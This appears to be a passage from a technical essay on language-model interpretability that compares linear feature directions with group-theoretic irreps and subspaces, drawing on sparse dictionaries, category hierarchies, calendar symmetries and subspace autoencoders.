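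This principle predicts that directions should persist in larger dictionaries, as about 70% do, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share directions. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that left Wikipedia out. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a counterpart in another. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and usually about zero.

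Researchers had observed that a direction for a broad category can disappear when a dictionary grows, leaving only directions for narrower categories. The theory predicts that the broad direction will return in a still larger dictionary. This happened for the feature "begins with the letter a", whose recovery first fell and then rose. Across letter prefixes, cities and biological species, average recovery at every level of the hierarchy was highest at the two largest dictionary sizes, 65,536 and 131,072. The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many directions per text as the largest ones did, so too strict a limit on that number may have caused it.

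A hierarchy makes the atoms less definite, however. Let a parent feature have strength p and direction P, and let its child have strength c and direction C. If the child is active only when the parent is, the same activation can be written in two ways:

pP + cC = (p + c)P + c(C − P).

Each side uses two directions, and the two sides have the same pattern of activity across inputs. The data therefore do not determine whether the unit for mammals is the mammal vector of Park and colleagues or its difference from the animal vector. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are not unique in this case, although the pattern of activity is.

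A more serious limitation for the question of irreps is that the theory's assumptions exclude a circle centred on the origin. The theory allows only positive strengths, so reaching every point of such a circle takes at least three directions. But it also requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, where K is the number that can be active at once, and three directions in a plane are always linearly dependent.

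The tests could not have detected a circle either. They count two directions as counterparts if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose two dictionaries each have four directions spaced 90 degrees apart in the same plane, rotated by a random angle. Each direction is then within 45 degrees of one in the other dictionary, so the tests count all four as shared even though their positions are arbitrary.

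### Four forms of the hypothesis

Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions of the linear representation hypothesis, and whether irreps contradict it depends on the version. The square formed by the seasons, with corners A, B, −A and −B, satisfies some versions but not others.

| Form | What it asserts | The four seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing a property always adds the same vector | False for "one season later": the step from spring to summer is B − A, and the step from summer to autumn is −A − B |
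| Decoding | A dot product recovers the property | True for the contrast between spring and autumn, false for the season's number from 1 to 4 |
| Superposition | The activation is a sum of feature vectors times their strengths | True for A and B, and equally for other pairs of directions in the plane |
| Subspace | The property occupies a linear subspace of some dimension | True for the plane |

An irrep is a linear subspace, so the irrep account is a special case of the subspace form. It contradicts the one-dimensional form and, for operations such as calendar shifts, the displacement form. The displacement form does hold for the evenly spaced line that Liu and colleagues' small networks learned for ordinary addition, because moving to the next number always adds the same vector.

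For truth and refusal, researchers have mostly used displacements. For truth, they subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Arditi and colleagues treated refusal in this way, in a study that Yao and colleagues discuss. Adding the resulting vector to the activations and removing its direction from them both had the intended effect on the model. Yao and colleagues object that these are two different claims, because the vector's length matters when one adds it but not when one removes its direction. Still, the interventions worked without any group, and there is no comparable result from the irrep account for refusal.

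The group in the paper by Yao and colleagues consists of changes of coordinates rather than symmetries of the data. A change of coordinates describes the same activations differently, whereas a calendar shift replaces one input with another. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every activation turns the displacement (1, 0) into (2, 0), and a probe (1, 0) must then become (½, 0) to give the same reading.

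The two kinds of group can be combined. If a calendar shift acts on the activations through a matrix R, then after a linear change of coordinates C it acts through CRC⁻¹. Invariant subspaces stay invariant, irreps stay irreducible, and characters do not change, though a circle may become an ellipse. So if the months carry a particular irrep, they carry it in any linear coordinates, but right angles may not be preserved. Yao and colleagues see the dispute over Park and colleagues' results as a question of which measure of angle to use.

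This matters inside attention layers, which compare positions in a text by taking dot products of vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. A model whose keys form a perfect circle can therefore be turned into one whose keys form an ellipse without changing what it computes. The irrep of the keys is the same in both models.

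### Linear without being one-dimensional

Chris Olah, who helped introduce the directional view in *Toy Models of Superposition*, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly. Olah describes linear behaviour as meaning that different features add together and that a more intense version of a feature is a scaled-up copy of a weaker one. Olah considers linearity much more important than one-dimensionality, and expects most interpretability work to need little change if features turn out to have several dimensions.

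In a circular feature of this kind, moving outwards from the centre increases the intensity, and moving around the circle changes the meaning. Each point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, so a researcher interested only in "March" can still use one direction. But there are infinitely many rays, and none is privileged. Olah suggests continuity as a reason to treat the rays as one feature, for example if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.

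Symmetry gives a different reason, which is that a calendar shift maps the ray for March to the ray for April even if nothing lies between them. The continuity and symmetry criteria give different answers for historical years, which lie on a continuous curve but have no cyclic symmetry, and for permutations of objects, which have a symmetry but no continuity.

Both criteria assume that a concept has some place in activation space. The essay against the strong feature hypothesis questions this assumption. A chess-playing network might store the rule for a knight's move and look it up, but it would then need a mechanism to apply the rule, and that mechanism cannot rely on further stored rules without end. At some point the network moves knights correctly without any part of the activation representing the rule. Intermediate quantities, such as a counter in an internal loop, may have a place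 in activation space but no meaning in terms of the input. Both possibilities count equally against irreps and directions as units of all features.

### Category trees have a symmetry

A hierarchy of categories can have a symmetry group. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that how often two words appear together depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet. In a small hierarchy, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Exchanging the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged. These exchanges generate a group with eight elements. The group is noncommutative because exchanging "flower" with "tree" and then the plant branch with the animal branch gives a different result from making the same exchanges in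 the opposite order.

Nava and Wyart's proof amounts to a decomposition into irreps, though they do not mention them. As a simple example, suppose the co-occurrence matrix entry is 1 for a word with itself and halves with every step. The seven dimensions then split as follows.

| Pattern over the seven words | Dimensions | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values for all words on the same level | 3 | 2.64, 0.66, 0.32 |
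| Opposite values for plants and animals | 2 | 1.5, 0.38 |
| Flower against tree, bird against fish | 2 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The last two patterns form a single irrep of dimension two, because exchanging plants with animals turns one contrast into the other, so their eigenvalues are equal. The largest eigenvalue mainly reflects what all seven words have in common. The division between plants and animals has the next largest, and the finer divisions follow. Nava and Wyart prove that broad divisions have larger eigenvalues than narrow ones whenever co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance.

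They tested this on trees with one more level, using up to 5,000 trees per root word. In embeddings made from co-occurrence counts and in the word vectors of Gemma 2B, the leading subspaces matched the predicted ones much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Their co-occurrence model also reproduced the angles of nearly 90 degrees between parent and child concepts. Park and colleagues had explained these angles by saying that the model treats animals and mammals as separate controls, but the angles can arise without that.

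WordNet as a whole is not symmetric, and the researchers sampled only perfectly regular trees. Shuffled words are also a weak baseline. A different tree over the same words would be a stronger one, like the rival group of chord operations in the Bach study.

Park and colleagues' tetrahedron fits the same description. If mammal, bird, reptile and fish are interchangeable, their symmetry group is the group of all permutations of four objects. Measured from the tetrahedron's centre, the four vertices span the group's standard irrep, which has dimension three. The same tetrahedron is four vectors in the directional account and one subspace in the irrep account.

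### Choosing the group afterwards

If a researcher may choose any group, the irrep account is empty, because every reported direction or plane could count as a success. Under the trivial group, which leaves every vector fixed, every line is an irrep, as the first examples showed. Any subspace of two or more dimensions is also an irrep if the group consists of all rotations of that subspace and leaves the rest of activation space fixed.

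Binary concepts illustrate the problem. Negation turns a true statement into a false one, and negating twice restores the original. The corresponding group has two elements, and all its irreps are one-dimensional. A single truth direction that negation reverses would therefore be an irrep. But this description adds to the directional account only if negation reverses that direction and leaves everything else unchanged, which has to be tested experimentally.

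Yao and colleagues face a similar difficulty with coordinate changes. One can always meet their requirements by allowing fewer changes, so they measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it still holds. For symmetries of data, a comparable rule would be to name the group before examining the activations, define it by how it acts on inputs, and check it against alternatives.

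The cases so far meet this standard to different degrees. Rotations of molecules meet it fully, because the group comes from physics, and so do the networks trained to compose permutations. The Bach study compared its group with relabelled chords and with a rival group. Category trees partly meet it, since WordNet fixes the tree in advance. Llama's arithmetic with months does not meet it, because researchers recognised the decimal circles only by looking inside the model.

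Nobody has specified a group in advance for a concept such as "cat", so the account makes no prediction about it that an experiment could refute. Specifying the group first makes the account testable, but only for concepts where someone can specify one.

### What the symmetry leaves fixed

Even a well-chosen group leaves most concepts unchanged. Shifting the calendar, for example, does not affect whether a text mentions a cat, is written in French or makes a true statement. All such concepts belong to the isotypic component of the trivial irrep, the part of activation space that the group fixes. Every line through the origin in this component is an irrep, and all of these irreps are isomorphic, so representation theory gives no preferred way to divide the component further.

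The component is usually very large. With their average subtracted, the activations for the twelve months span at most 11 dimensions. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, the calendar shifts therefore give no information about at least 3,989 dimensions. The scalars in networks for molecules raised the same problem.

One reply is to use more groups. Months, chords and stars each have their own group, and together these groups divide more of the space than any one alone. But a concept that none of them changes still falls into the remainder, which at present includes most concepts.

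Another reply is to divide the remainder using something other than symmetry. For example, the category tree's first three dimensions are three copies of the trivial irrep. Exchanging branches does not distinguish them, but the co-occurrence matrix does, because it has a different eigenvalue on each. However, Nava and Wyart's general theorem does not determine where the second and third copies rank among the other patterns, so they also had to assume that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance.

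Sparsity is another possible criterion. Peng and colleagues' theorem identifies individual directions from the way features combine, without needing a group. Their comparison of dictionaries also suggests that sparsity is the better criterion for a space as varied as a language model's, since sparse directions recurred across collections of text far more often than principal components, which are eigenvectors. Irreps could then describe the concepts that a known symmetry moves, and sparse directions those it leaves fixed. This is a reasonable way to analyse a network, but it gives up the claim that irreps are the units of features in general.

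### From directions to subspaces

The choice of unit affects the tools researchers build. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and a sparse autoencoder can represent each one with only one direction. With four evenly spaced directions, it loses 18% of the activations' squared length on average. With twelve directions it loses 2.3%, and with 24 it loses 0.6%. Adding directions always reduces the loss, so the number of directions the autoencoder finds reflects the size of its dictionary and not the structure of the feature.

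When the circle has only twelve points, as with the months, twelve directions reproduce every point exactly. The autoencoder then returns twelve features that look unrelated, and the cycle is visible only in the angles between them, which Engels and colleagues used in their search. Park and colleagues expect a related difficulty with hierarchies, where the directions for animal, mammal and bird are so similar that they are hard to separate. They suggest using the animal vector together with the differences from it.

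A dictionary of subspaces avoids splitting the circle in the first place. It writes the activation as

B₁s₁ + B₂s₂ + …,

where each Bᵢ is a matrix with a few columns and each sᵢ is a short list of coordinates. The limit applies to the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. One block with two columns reproduces the whole circle exactly. Rotating the columns and the coordinates together changes nothing, so the method does not pretend that any axis within the plane is special. *From Directions to Regions* likewise takes subspaces as its units, and Gorton's group crosscoder links the directions of one feature through a known symmetry.

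A block is not necessarily an irrep, however. Researchers choose its number of columns, and a block with more columns than it needs can combine two unrelated directions that happen to occur together. It can also combine several irreps. For dates spread evenly through the year, the once-a-year wave determines the twice-a-year wave, and both are present whenever a text mentions a date. By the statistical definition of Engels and colleagues, the two waves form one irreducible four-dimensional feature, and a dictionary of subspaces may well put them in one block. But calendar shifts rotate the two waves' planes at different speeds, so the block splits into two irreps of dimension two. The activations alone do not show whether the network uses the block as one unit or two. A researcher could test this by rotating one plane without the other and checking whether the model's answers change.
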